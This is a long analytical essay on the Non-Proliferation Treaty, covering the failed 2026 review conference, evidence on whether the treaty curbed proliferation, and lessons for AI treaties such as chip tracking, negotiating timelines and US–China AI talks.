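More countries were responsible for the failure in 2026. The conference opened in New York on 27 April, two months after the United States and Israel attacked Iran for the second time. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a draft early to leave more time for bargaining, and by the last day he had cut it from 13 pages to eight. The final version dropped paragraphs on NATO's nuclear sharing, North Korea and the safety of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, according to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026).

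The final draft stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Article II already forbids this to Iran and every other non-nuclear-weapon state, so the dispute was about naming Iran. The United States insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that Viet had removed an earlier passage condemning the attacks on Iran's inspected plants, according to diplomats interviewed for *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). On 22 May Viet announced that there was no consensus and did not put the text forward, so neither government had to block it openly.

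Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should stop concentrating on regional disputes, because such disputes have now caused three in a row to fail. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, thinks that blaming the failure on the wording about Iran hides how weak the rest of the draft was. The drafting record supports Wan. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers, who disagreed on almost everything else, worked together to remove specific commitments of their own. An early draft called on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, but the last draft asked only for "constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions". The nuclear powers also weakened a plan for them to answer questions about their arsenals at each review. The United States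 tried to delete a passage urging the nuclear powers to ratify the test-ban treaty, but other countries saved it.

If Iran and the United States had settled their dispute, the parties would have adopted a disarmament text much weaker than those of 2000 and 2010. Elbahtimy found that by the end many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared whether the draft passed.

Governments and researchers disagree about how much harm the three failed conferences have done. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* (2026) argues that a final document is the wrong measure of a conference's success. The legal case for this view is strong, because the parties' duties come from the treaty, which is permanent, and from safeguards agreements that stay in force regardless of a conference's outcome. The treaty also survived the failures of 1980, 1990 and 2005, although three conferences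 had never failed in a row before.

Elbahtimy calls this argument "self-soothing". He argues that a treaty's strength comes from its political authority, and that members who cannot agree on its basic purposes will invest less in it. *Three Strikes* (2026), from the Washington nuclear security group NTI, finds both views partly right and warns that talk of collapse could become self-fulfilling.

The failed conferences have damaged disarmament much more than the ban on acquiring weapons. Inspectors do not need a conference document to enter a plant, and no country has left the treaty over a failed review. But the pressure on the nuclear powers to disarm comes largely from what they agree to at these meetings. In 2026, Russia, China and Iran also blocked a last attempt to agree at least on improving the review process. The next conference is due in 2031, 21 years after the parties last agreed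 on any steps towards disarmament.

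## How much the treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons

On 21 March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. A moment later he spoke of "15 or 20 or 25 nations". Four countries had nuclear weapons at the time. Nine have them in late 2026, and a tenth, South Africa, gave its weapons up. People who think the NPT has worked often start from the gap between Kennedy's forecast and the actual number.

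The gap between Kennedy's forecast and the outcome is a poor measure of the treaty, partly because the forecast was conditional. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, was answering a question about the stalled talks on a nuclear test ban, and described what might happen "unless we are successful". He had a reason to make failure sound bad, and he got a partial ban that August. He had also overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons before. Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) quotes his claim as a candidate in 1960 that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964. Only five countries had tested a bomb by then.

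### The study behind the warning

Kennedy took his figures from a secret memorandum that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a month earlier. McNamara thought that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973, and that many others could follow because the cost might fall to between a half and a fifth of its current level. Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, reproduces the memorandum's table of 19 countries. It has a column on how much each country wanted nuclear arms, which Kennedy did not mention in public. Some of its entries were:

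| Country | Years to a first test | Motivation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Probably had a bomb by 1967 |
| Egypt | Over 10 | Moderate to high | No bomb |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | No bomb |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | No bomb |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | No bomb |
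| Italy | 5–6 | Low | No bomb |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | No bomb |

McNamara rated only five of the 19 countries as even moderately motivated, and one of those was France, which already had the bomb. Of the ten he rated low or very low, only India went on to build a bomb, and he had noted that its attitude depended on China. His motivation ratings were therefore a much better guide to the spread of nuclear weapons than the number of countries that could build a bomb.

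Of the countries on this list, the treaty is most likely to have made a difference in West Germany and Egypt, the two that McNamara thought were motivated to build a bomb but that never did. But other things restrained both countries. West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, asked the Soviet Union and China for bombs, and both refused. According to Lavoy, Egypt gave up the effort after losing the war of June 1967 and signed the treaty a year later, hoping that Israel would do the same.

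American forecasts also changed too much from year to year to show how many nuclear states there would have been without the treaty. In June 1963, intelligence analysts counted eight countries besides France with the means to build and deliver nuclear weapons within a decade. They put the cost of a minimal programme at $140–180 million up to the first test, and judged that politics would probably matter more than wealth or skill (declassified copy at The Black Vault). By January 1966, more than two years before the treaty opened for signature, they expected only India to start a weapons programme in the next several years. Yet in 1975, with the treaty in force, the CIA listed ten potential nuclear states, as Robichaud notes in Asterisk.

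The pace of proliferation before the treaty is a better baseline than the forecasts. Counting Israel, six states built a nuclear weapon in the 25 years before the treaty took effect. Four have done so in the 56 years since: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. The pace fell from about one new nuclear state every four years to one every 14, although many more countries could afford a bomb by then. Something restrained them, but it may not have been the treaty alone, because American alliances, export controls and sanctions also grew during those decades.

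### Why members and non-members are hard to compare

North Korea is the only country that has joined the treaty and gone on to build nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Africa all built theirs outside it. This pattern is weaker evidence for the treaty than it seems, because countries that do not want a bomb give up nothing by joining, so a treaty with no effect could produce the same pattern.

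Treaty members could be less likely than non-members to start nuclear weapons programmes even if the treaty changed nobody's behaviour. Suppose that 130 of 150 countries have no interest in the bomb, and that each of the other 20 has a 10 per cent chance of starting a programme in any year, whether or not it belongs to the treaty. If all 130 uninterested countries join, along with 10 of the interested ones, the average member has a 0.7 per cent chance of starting a programme in a given year. The average non-member has a 10 per cent chance, which is 14 times as high.

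Some states clearly decided to forgo nuclear weapons before they joined the treaty, a pattern researchers call selection. Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear plants to each other's inspectors in 1991, years before they joined. South Africa dismantled its bombs before it signed. Regional treaties show something similar. In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li examined the 109 countries eligible to join nuclear-weapon-free zones and found that those with military conflicts or nuclear resources were less likely to ratify.

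### What the statistical studies found

Researchers who study the question statistically record whether each country had a weapons programme in each year, then look for conditions associated with having one. They first have to decide what counts as a programme. In a widely used 2004 study, Sonali Singh and Christopher Way sorted 154 countries between 1945 and 2000 into four levels: no noticeable interest, serious exploration, a programme to build weapons, and possession. A country moved from exploring to building when, for example, its senior leaders decided to make a bomb or it developed technology with no other use. It reached possession when it tested or assembled a weapon.

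Such a data set contains thousands of yearly records but few nuclear weapons programmes. The political scientist Philipp Bleek counts more than 30 countries that have explored the nuclear option. At most about 20 have started a weapons programme, and ten have built a bomb. Programmes by treaty members are rarer still. Changing the dates or status of one or two countries can therefore change the result, and the right dates are often unclear because governments keep such programmes secret.

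Of the thirteen quantitative studies that had tested the link between NPT membership and proliferation by 2016, six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The count comes from *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an assessment by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke's 2007 study, which covers 1939 to 1992, had a mixed result. It found that countries that had joined the treaty were less likely to start weapons programmes, but that the treaty had not reduced proliferation in the world as a whole. This is roughly what one would expect if countries mainly joined or stayed out according to whether they already wanted nuclear weapons.

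*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, is the most serious attempt to correct for selection. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, based on what was known about it that year. They then paired members' records with very similar records of non-members and compared how often the countries in each group sought nuclear weapons. The estimated probability that a country sought them in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

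This is a large difference, and according to CSIS, only a quite powerful hidden factor could reverse the result. One obvious candidate is a leader's secret wish for a bomb. A leader with that wish has a reason both to stay out of the treaty and to start a programme, and has every reason to hide it from the people who compile the data. The method also needs non-members to compare with, and by 2000 only Cuba, India, Israel and Pakistan remained outside the treaty. Most of the useful comparisons therefore come from the treaty's first two decades, before the Additional Protocol existed.

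Comparing members with non-members could also understate the treaty's effect, because the treaty may have made non-members less likely to build bombs too. It may have done so by reassuring the neighbours of members, or by giving suppliers a reason to refuse sales to countries outside it.

A further study, summarized by the Rising Powers Initiative, treats proliferation as a process that can be reversed. It found that the non-proliferation regime (the treaty and the agreements around it) discouraged countries from starting a weapons programme, but made countries that already had one less likely to give it up. The second result may again be a selection effect. If the regime deters governments with a weak interest in the bomb, those that still have programmes will be the most determined.

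The statistics make it more likely than not that the treaty had some effect, but they are too fragile to support the claim that it cut the risk to a sixth.

### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan both signed the treaty on the first day, but both worked on nuclear weapons during the 1970s.

The South Korean president, Park Chung Hee, began seeking nuclear weapons after the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from his country in 1971. He arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. South Korea ratified the treaty in April 1975, under American and Canadian pressure, while the weapons work continued. American officials then warned Park that buying the French plant would endanger loans for a power reactor and South Korea's whole security relationship with the United States. He cancelled the purchase in January 1976, and American intelligence later concluded that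 he had suspended the weapons programme by the end of that year.

Taiwan began its weapons programme after China's first test and continued it after ratifying the treaty in 1970. It bought a Canadian research reactor similar in design to the one that made India's plutonium, and built a small reprocessing laboratory. In 1976 IAEA inspectors raised questions about the reactor's fuel, which added to American suspicions. Under American pressure, Taiwan promised not to reprocess, and dismantled the laboratory the following year. It resumed some of the work in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy head of its nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, fled to the United States, which then made Taiwan shut the reactor permanently.

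In both cases, American pressure stopped the weapons program after treaty membership had failed to. Both governments had wanted a bomb because they doubted American protection, but they gave it up because they still depended on that protection. Alliance with the United States was not enough by itself to explain this result, since a less dependent ally could ignore American pressure, as France did.

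Nicholas Miller built a broader argument on these two cases in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). He argues that American laws of the late 1970s made the threat of sanctions credible, so countries that depended on the United States for trade or security stopped starting nuclear weapons programmes. Sanctions seem to fail because countries such as Pakistan and North Korea carried on with their programmes despite them. Miller's explanation is that the countries that still started programmes were isolated and had little to lose. He supports this with data on the world's countries from 1950 to 2000. Bell (2023) also lists sanctions among the American policies that deterred states from starting programmes.

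Miller explains convincingly why imposed sanctions have such a poor record. It is harder to show that the threat of sanctions prevented many programmes, since this again requires estimating how many countries would otherwise have started one. Taiwan fits the theory poorly, because it depended heavily on the United States and still resumed weapons work after the sanctions laws had passed. Civil nuclear industry may have strengthened the threat of sanctions. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that nuclear power gives a country more technical capacity to make a bomb but also makes a parallel weapons programme easier to detect. Suppliers can also cut off imported reactors and fuel, as South Korea and Taiwan both learned.

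### Sweden, domestic politics and technical difficulty

Sweden had no formal ally that could threaten it. It had been studying nuclear weapons since 1945, and in the 1950s it planned reactors that could supply plutonium as well as power and heat. In September 1961, American analysts thought Sweden had not decided whether to build nuclear weapons, but could probably test a device by 1965 or 1966 if it decided in 1963 to build them (Office of the Historian, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61*, 1961).

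The Swedish government never decided to build the bomb. The governing Social Democrats were split, and the party's women's organization campaigned against it. From the late 1950s the government postponed the question while allowing some research to continue. By the mid-1960s many officers had concluded that a small arsenal would take money from the rest of the armed forces and might attract a Soviet attack. Swedish planners privately expected American help in a war, and Swedish industry could get enriched fuel from the United States if it promised to use the fuel peacefully. Sweden signed the treaty in August 1968 and ratified it in January 1970.

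The treaty came too late to be the main reason for Sweden's choice not to build nuclear weapons, but it probably made the choice easier to keep. After 1970, a Swedish government could no longer reverse the policy without breaking a promise, as it still could in 1965. It also had some assurance that West Germany would accept the same limits.

Sweden fits an explanation based on domestic politics. The political scientist Etel Solingen argues that leaders who rely on trade and foreign investment to stay in power tend not to seek nuclear weapons, while leaders who cut their economies off from the world are more willing to. The National Security Archive notes that she credits the non-proliferation regime with some successes but thinks political survival at home may have mattered more. Iraq, Libya and North Korea fit her account well. South Korea and Taiwan fit it only partly, because both were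 building export economies when they started their weapons programmes, though their need for trade helps explain why they stopped.

Technical difficulty explains less. It helps explain why some countries that tried to build a bomb, such as Libya, failed. It does not explain why Sweden, Canada, West Germany and Japan did not build one even though they had the engineers, or why Pakistan and North Korea did even though they were much poorer. Difficulty also depends partly on policy. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, an article in *International Security*, argues that fewer countries can get what they need for a weapons programme when nuclear suppliers act as a cartel, and that great-power competition makes it harder for suppliers to cooperate in this way.

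### Superpower collusion and American strategy

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the treaty worked because Washington and Moscow agreed to restrain their own allies as well as other countries. In their model, the superpowers can coerce only a few states, so most others must comply voluntarily in return for benefits such as civil nuclear technology.

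The Cold War record supports much of this. McNamara's table lists "USSR prohibits" for East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan not to build nuclear weapons, and the two superpowers together stopped South Africa's planned test in 1977. But cooperation had limits. Kennedy's officials considered a joint attack with the Soviet Union on China's nuclear plants, but Moscow rejected the idea. The United States also tolerated Israel's bomb and, for most of the 1980s, Pakistan's programme.

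CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* raises a different objection, that a treaty dependent on an arrangement between two Cold War superpowers should have weakened when the Cold War ended. Instead France, China, Argentina and Brazil joined, and the members made it permanent. Coe and Vaynman could reply that the United States was strong enough in the 1990s to do most of the enforcing itself, and that Russia had no reason to object. The present is therefore a harder test of their theory than the 1990s were.

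The historian Francis Gavin emphasizes the role of the United States alone. In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), he argues that keeping other countries from getting the bomb has been a central aim of American strategy since 1945. In his account, the United States has pursued this aim against friends as well as enemies, through treaties, alliances, arms sales, export controls, sanctions and threats of force. This explains why it was so hard on South Korea, an ally it was defending against North Korea.

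Gavin's term covers so many tools that almost any case of restraint can count as a success for it. It also suggests that the American aim was more constant than it was. Nixon told his officials not to press other governments to ratify the treaty. American intelligence had already warned in January 1966 that the superpowers "may not be prepared to give nonproliferation priority over other policy objectives", which is a fair description of American policy towards Pakistan after 1979.

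### Separating the treaty from the pressure

India and Taiwan make a fairly close comparison because each had a Canadian research reactor of similar design and a hostile, nuclear-armed China next door. India, which had no treaty obligations and no inspectors at its reactor, went on to test a nuclear device, while Taiwan, which had joined the treaty and had inspectors, never reached a test. But Taiwan also relied on the United States for arms and reactor fuel, and India could much more easily refuse American demands. The comparison cannot show whether the treaty or American leverage mattered more, because Taiwan was subject to both.

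Much of the pressure also relied on the treaty. American officials could ask Taiwan to keep a promise it had already made, which is easier than asking a government to accept a new restriction, and inspectors gave them evidence. When India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, the Security Council condemned them but imposed no sanctions. It did impose sanctions on Iran, which had not built a bomb, after the IAEA's Board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement. The treaty and its inspections gave other governments grounds for action against Iran that they lacked against India.

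Kaplow (2015) found statistical evidence of a similar link. He used countries' membership in non-proliferation agreements to estimate their attitudes, and found that a country's pattern of membership significantly affected how likely others were to take costly action against it if it sought nuclear weapons. He argues that governments treat these memberships as a sign of whether pressure is likely to work.

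Some assessments avoid the problem by crediting the treaty with everything connected to it. In Brookings' *Experts assess the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, the former American official Robert Einhorn groups the treaty with the norm against proliferation, export controls, IAEA monitoring and the threat of sanctions. Bell instead counts persuading reluctant states to sign the NPT as one of several successes of American policy. The same events can support either account, so an estimate of how many bombs the treaty prevented depends heavily on what "the treaty" includes.

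By themselves, the treaty's text and the promises in it had little direct effect on governments that badly wanted a bomb. Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Taiwan all ran weapons programmes while they were members. The treaty probably had more effect on governments like Sweden's, which could have built a bomb but were undecided or mainly worried about what their neighbours would do. Such countries rarely appear in the statistics because they never started a programme that anyone could count. Their restraint also made the hard cases easier to deal with, since the United States could not have pressed 20 countries at once the way it pressed Taiwan.

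The treaty may now be losing the great-power pressure that has backed it. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that competition between the United States, Russia and China is eroding the cooperation that non-proliferation has depended on. Russia and China supported reporting Iran to the Security Council in 2006 but opposed it in 2026, although the legal duties had not changed.

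## The treaty's timetable and the pace of AI

The NPT entered into force in March 1970, 8 years and 3 months after the Irish resolution of December 1961. That total is a poor guide to how long an AI treaty would take, because it includes time spent on disputes over NATO and inspectors and on waiting for ratifications.

| Stage | Full months | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| Irish resolution (4 December 1961) to first full draft (17 August 1965) | 44 | Talks on general disarmament, then the dispute over NATO's proposed nuclear fleet |
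| First full draft to agreement on Articles I and II (December 1966) | 16 | The same dispute |
| Articles I and II to complete draft (18 January 1968) | 13 | Consulting allies, and the terms for inspecting Euratom's members |
| Complete draft to signature (1 July 1968) | 5 | Amendments and the UN vote |
| Signature to entry into force (5 March 1970) | 20 | Ratification |

Most of the delay came from a dispute over what the treaty would ban, which better procedure would not have settled. The United States and the Soviet Union could not write a ban on transferring nuclear weapons until they had decided whether a shared NATO fleet would count as a transfer. The 1962 talks on general disarmament were the clearest waste of time.

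Much of the 20-month delay after signature was also political rather than procedural. Washington and Moscow did not sign their ratifications until late November 1969, so the need for 40 other ratifications added about three months at most. The rest of the delay came from the Senate's hesitation and from governments waiting for one another.

### What 34 months did to AI

The drafting stage, from the first full text to signature, took 34 months. In November 2023, 34 months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's GPT-4 was still about the best model available. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it scores GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-6 Astra at 167.

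The index has no natural unit, so the gain of 41 points over the 34 months is easier to judge against other gains on the same scale. It was about 1.7 times the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which was released in August 2025 and scored 150. It does not mean that models became a third more capable. The best score rose by about 25 points in the last 20 months of the period, which is as long as the NPT's ratification took.

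Nothing comparable happened to the subject of the NPT while diplomats were drafting it. A bomb needed the same two materials in 1968 as in 1965, and the text did not depend on how powerful the bombs were. A rule about AI can go out of date much faster. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American companies to report any model that they trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. About a year later OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by computing for longer after a user had asked a question. A threshold based only on training misses that kind of improvement. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

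This is a problem for treaties that use a model's size or test scores to define what they restrict. It matters much less for a duty to report serious accidents, which would have meant roughly the same thing in 2023 as in 2026.

### The test ban of 1963

The Partial Test Ban Treaty is the usual example of fast nuclear diplomacy. American, British and Soviet negotiators opened their final talks in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and initialled a treaty on 25 July. Their governments signed it on 5 August, the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September, and it took effect on 10 October, less than three months after the Moscow talks began.

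Those ten days followed almost five years of work. Scientists from both sides had met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to discuss how to detect tests, and the three governments had been negotiating since that October. They kept failing to agree on underground tests, which are hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year in the Soviet Union, but Khrushchev would allow only two or three.

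The negotiators finished quickly because they dropped that question. The treaty bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory. It permits underground tests as long as the radioactive debris stays within the country's borders, and it has no inspections. Britain and the United States had proposed a draft of such a ban in August 1962, so the Moscow talks started with a text. Only three governments had to agree to the treaty and ratify it.

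The 1963 partial test ban largely ended fallout from superpower tests, but it barely slowed the development of weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their testing underground and carried out more tests after 1963 than before. Governments did not finish negotiating a complete ban until 1996. The partial ban probably made a complete one less urgent, since fallout had been the public's main worry.

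An AI treaty could be negotiated just as quickly if it covered only what governments can already observe from outside. Such a treaty may be worth having, but the activities that worry people most, such as training a dangerous model in secret, are more like the underground tests, which were hard to observe from outside.

### A forecast of four years

In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated how long the United States and China would need to agree on banning the most dangerous AI training. The agreement would require extensive checks and forbid companies and governments to train models likely to be both powerful and misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers did not intend. His best guess was about four years from when leaders and the public became seriously alarmed to a signed agreement, with a 90 per cent range of two to eight years.

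Guest took a weighted average of the negotiating times for five groups of past agreements. The group averages ranged from 2.9 years for multilateral treaties since 1945 to 9.4 years for richer countries' safeguards agreements with the IAEA. The weighted average was 4.5 years, which he shortened a little, mainly because he expected frightened governments to hurry.

This result depends heavily on the safeguards agreements. Without them, Guest's weights give an average of about 3.3 years for the other four groups. The agreements are relevant because an AI agreement with serious checks would also need inspection terms of some kind, and those terms are what took the IAEA and its members so long. One could still argue for leaving them out, since many of those countries were in no hurry and had already signed the NPT.

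The NPT fits the forecast fairly well. If China's first nuclear test in October 1964 was the moment of alarm, countries began signing the treaty 3 years and 8 months later. This is weak confirmation, since Guest included the NPT in one of his groups.

The estimate also depends on governments negotiating seriously, and Guest gave that only about a 40 per cent chance even if leaders and the public in both countries were alarmed and campaigners pushed hard for an agreement. His four-year estimate therefore applies only to the cases that succeed. He also made it before the AI advances of the past three years. Even if both governments had become alarmed enough in December 2026, on his central estimate they would sign at the end of 2030.

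### Ways to go faster

The NPT's main breakthrough came from private talks between Washington and Moscow in the autumn of 1966. Guest thought the most promising route to an AI treaty was for the United States to settle its terms informally with close allies and then negotiate with China. He doubted that other countries could lead, because they could not make the two powers join. The drawback is that other countries receive a finished text, as India did in 1968, and some will refuse it. For AI, these refusals would matter less at first, because companies in the United States and China build the most capable models, but they would matter more as other countries caught up.

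Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states can agree to apply a treaty provisionally, before it formally takes effect. Syria did this in 2013, when it promised to follow the Chemical Weapons Convention during the 30 days before the convention bound it. Provisional application could remove much of a delay like the NPT's 20 months, but only for governments that have already decided to join. It would not have covered West Germany, for example, before that country signed the NPT in November 1969. An American president would also need a basis in domestic law to use it to impose new duties on AI companies, which might still mean going to Congress.

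Diplomats can put a treaty's basic promises in a short main text and the technical details in annexes that are easier to change. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which covers chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a qualified majority of the parties can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical if they cannot reach consensus. The decision binds every party without a new round of ratification. An AI treaty could let its parties adjust computing thresholds in the same way. The NPT has no similar procedure, and its parties have never amended it.

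The NPT's inspection article shows that leaving details for later can bring signature forward but also leave a treaty without working inspections for years. The drafters got their signatures by deferring the inspection terms, and Euratom's inspection agreement took effect almost nine years after the treaty opened for signature. An AI treaty would need at least its first annex ready on the day it took effect.

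**Verification research before agreement.** Governments can work out how to check a promise before they decide to make it. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of seismologists to plan a worldwide system for exchanging earthquake data. The group tested the system long before negotiations on a complete nuclear test ban began in 1994, and the negotiators finished in under three years. For AI, Guest gave the highest priority to the same kind of work, developing methods to monitor how companies use large amounts of computing power.

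Research is the only one of the four that governments can begin without each other's consent, and it would keep much of its value if the treaty took a different form than they expected. But research cannot make governments willing to agree, and several of the states whose ratification the comprehensive test ban needs still refuse to join, even though it has a working detection network. None of the four methods would have done much to shorten the longest delay in the NPT's history, the dispute over NATO's fleet, because Washington and Moscow wanted different things.

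### Where the American–Chinese talks stand

American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under Trump, the talks have moved into the two countries' trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first such session took place in September, during the eighth round of trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it.

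Later that month Trump and Xi agreed at the White House to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. In the two official texts in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the Americans call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese call it the "AI Dialogue". The channel resembles the "hotline", a teleprinter link that Washington and Moscow agreed on in June 1963. It might prevent a misunderstanding, but it does not restrict what either country builds.

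Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that the next session was due on 27 November, but it is not clear whether it took place.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He gave both a broad version, covering "any military decisions", and a narrower one, under which no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The difference could matter a great deal in practice, but there is no text to settle it. VOA's *US,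 China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the summit. Neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

The United States and China do not yet have an outline for an AI development treaty comparable to the Irish resolution of December 1961, which outlined what a nuclear treaty should forbid and to whom. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. Three days before the summit, his government had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China's foreign ministry said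 that China wants the UN to be the main forum for AI rules but is willing to keep talking to Washington directly, as reported in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

At a forum in Hong Kong, Chinese experts who advise on AI policy rejected calls to slow AI development, which the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had made in essays published on 30 November. They favoured working with the United States on safety. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee, would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports, as in civil aviation. The two governments have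 already agreed to exchange warnings about serious incidents, so a written duty to report them is probably the easiest place to start.

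## What AI treaty proposals take from nuclear inspections and violations

The more ambitious proposals for an AI treaty would limit which models companies can train, rather than only require them to report accidents. Most of these proposals borrow the IAEA's basic method. IAEA inspectors cannot see what a government knows or intends, so they track the material that every nuclear bomb needs. For advanced AI, the equivalent would be the specialized chips that companies use to train their models.

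### Counting chips

To train a model, a company feeds it huge amounts of data and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the results improve. Engineers measure this work in operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The largest training runs use thousands of chips for weeks or months, and those chips come from very few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Nuclear technology always had more suppliers. Pakistan, for example, bought many of its centrifuge parts from ordinary engineering firms.

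Chips are also easier to count than plutonium. A large reprocessing plant can show a shortfall of 40 kg through measurement error alone. Chips have serial numbers, and an inspector who counts 9,990 where the register lists 10,000 knows that ten are missing.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because the same chips can run a model for customers one day and train a banned one the next. Inspectors could monitor power use and the traffic between chips. They could also repeat samples of the training. The operator would save copies of the model at intervals, and inspectors would rerun the steps between two copies to check that the declared code and data turn the first into the second.

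In his 2023 study of nuclear verification, Baker was cautiously optimistic about such a system. He considered the likely objections (exposed secrets, cost and the lack of legal precedent) and concluded that governments could reduce each problem to a level that nuclear arms control had managed. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, had accepted some loss of secrecy by telling each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. But his conclusion depends on governments first developing ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them. They would also need to start with a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly, since every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one.

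In 2024, Akash Wasil and co-authors compared five security agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on export controls. The most worrying precedent among them is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a very large secret biological weapons programme while a member.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", but most of the analyses stress the model's limits. The more recent ones tend to favour controlling chips over trying to inspect software.

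### A draft treaty

The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone. By superintelligence they mean AI much better than people at every mental task. The book's website, If Anyone Builds It, carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose drafters describe its numbers as best guesses. Its main rules are:

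- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or train an existing one further with more than 10<sup>23</sup>.
- Anyone planning a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations must first report it, with the training code, to a new International Superintelligence Agency. The agency can refuse, and 30 days of silence counts as approval.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a registered site that the agency monitors.
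- The agency tracks new AI chips from the factory onwards, and a factory that it cannot monitor must stop making them.
- Members must restrict research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train.

The ceiling is low by current standards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a fuller version of the plan by MIRI researchers, estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. The treaty would let people keep using such models but not train new ones with that much computation.

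The 16-chip limit fits the ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations fairly well, since 16 H100s running at half their top speed would need about four years to reach it. But they would reach 10<sup>22</sup> in about two weeks, so the owner of a small unregistered cluster could easily carry out runs that they should have reported.

| Subject | NPT and its inspections | Draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | Five states may keep the weapons | The same training limits for every member |
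| First declarations | Up to about two years after joining | Chips registered and moved within 120 days |
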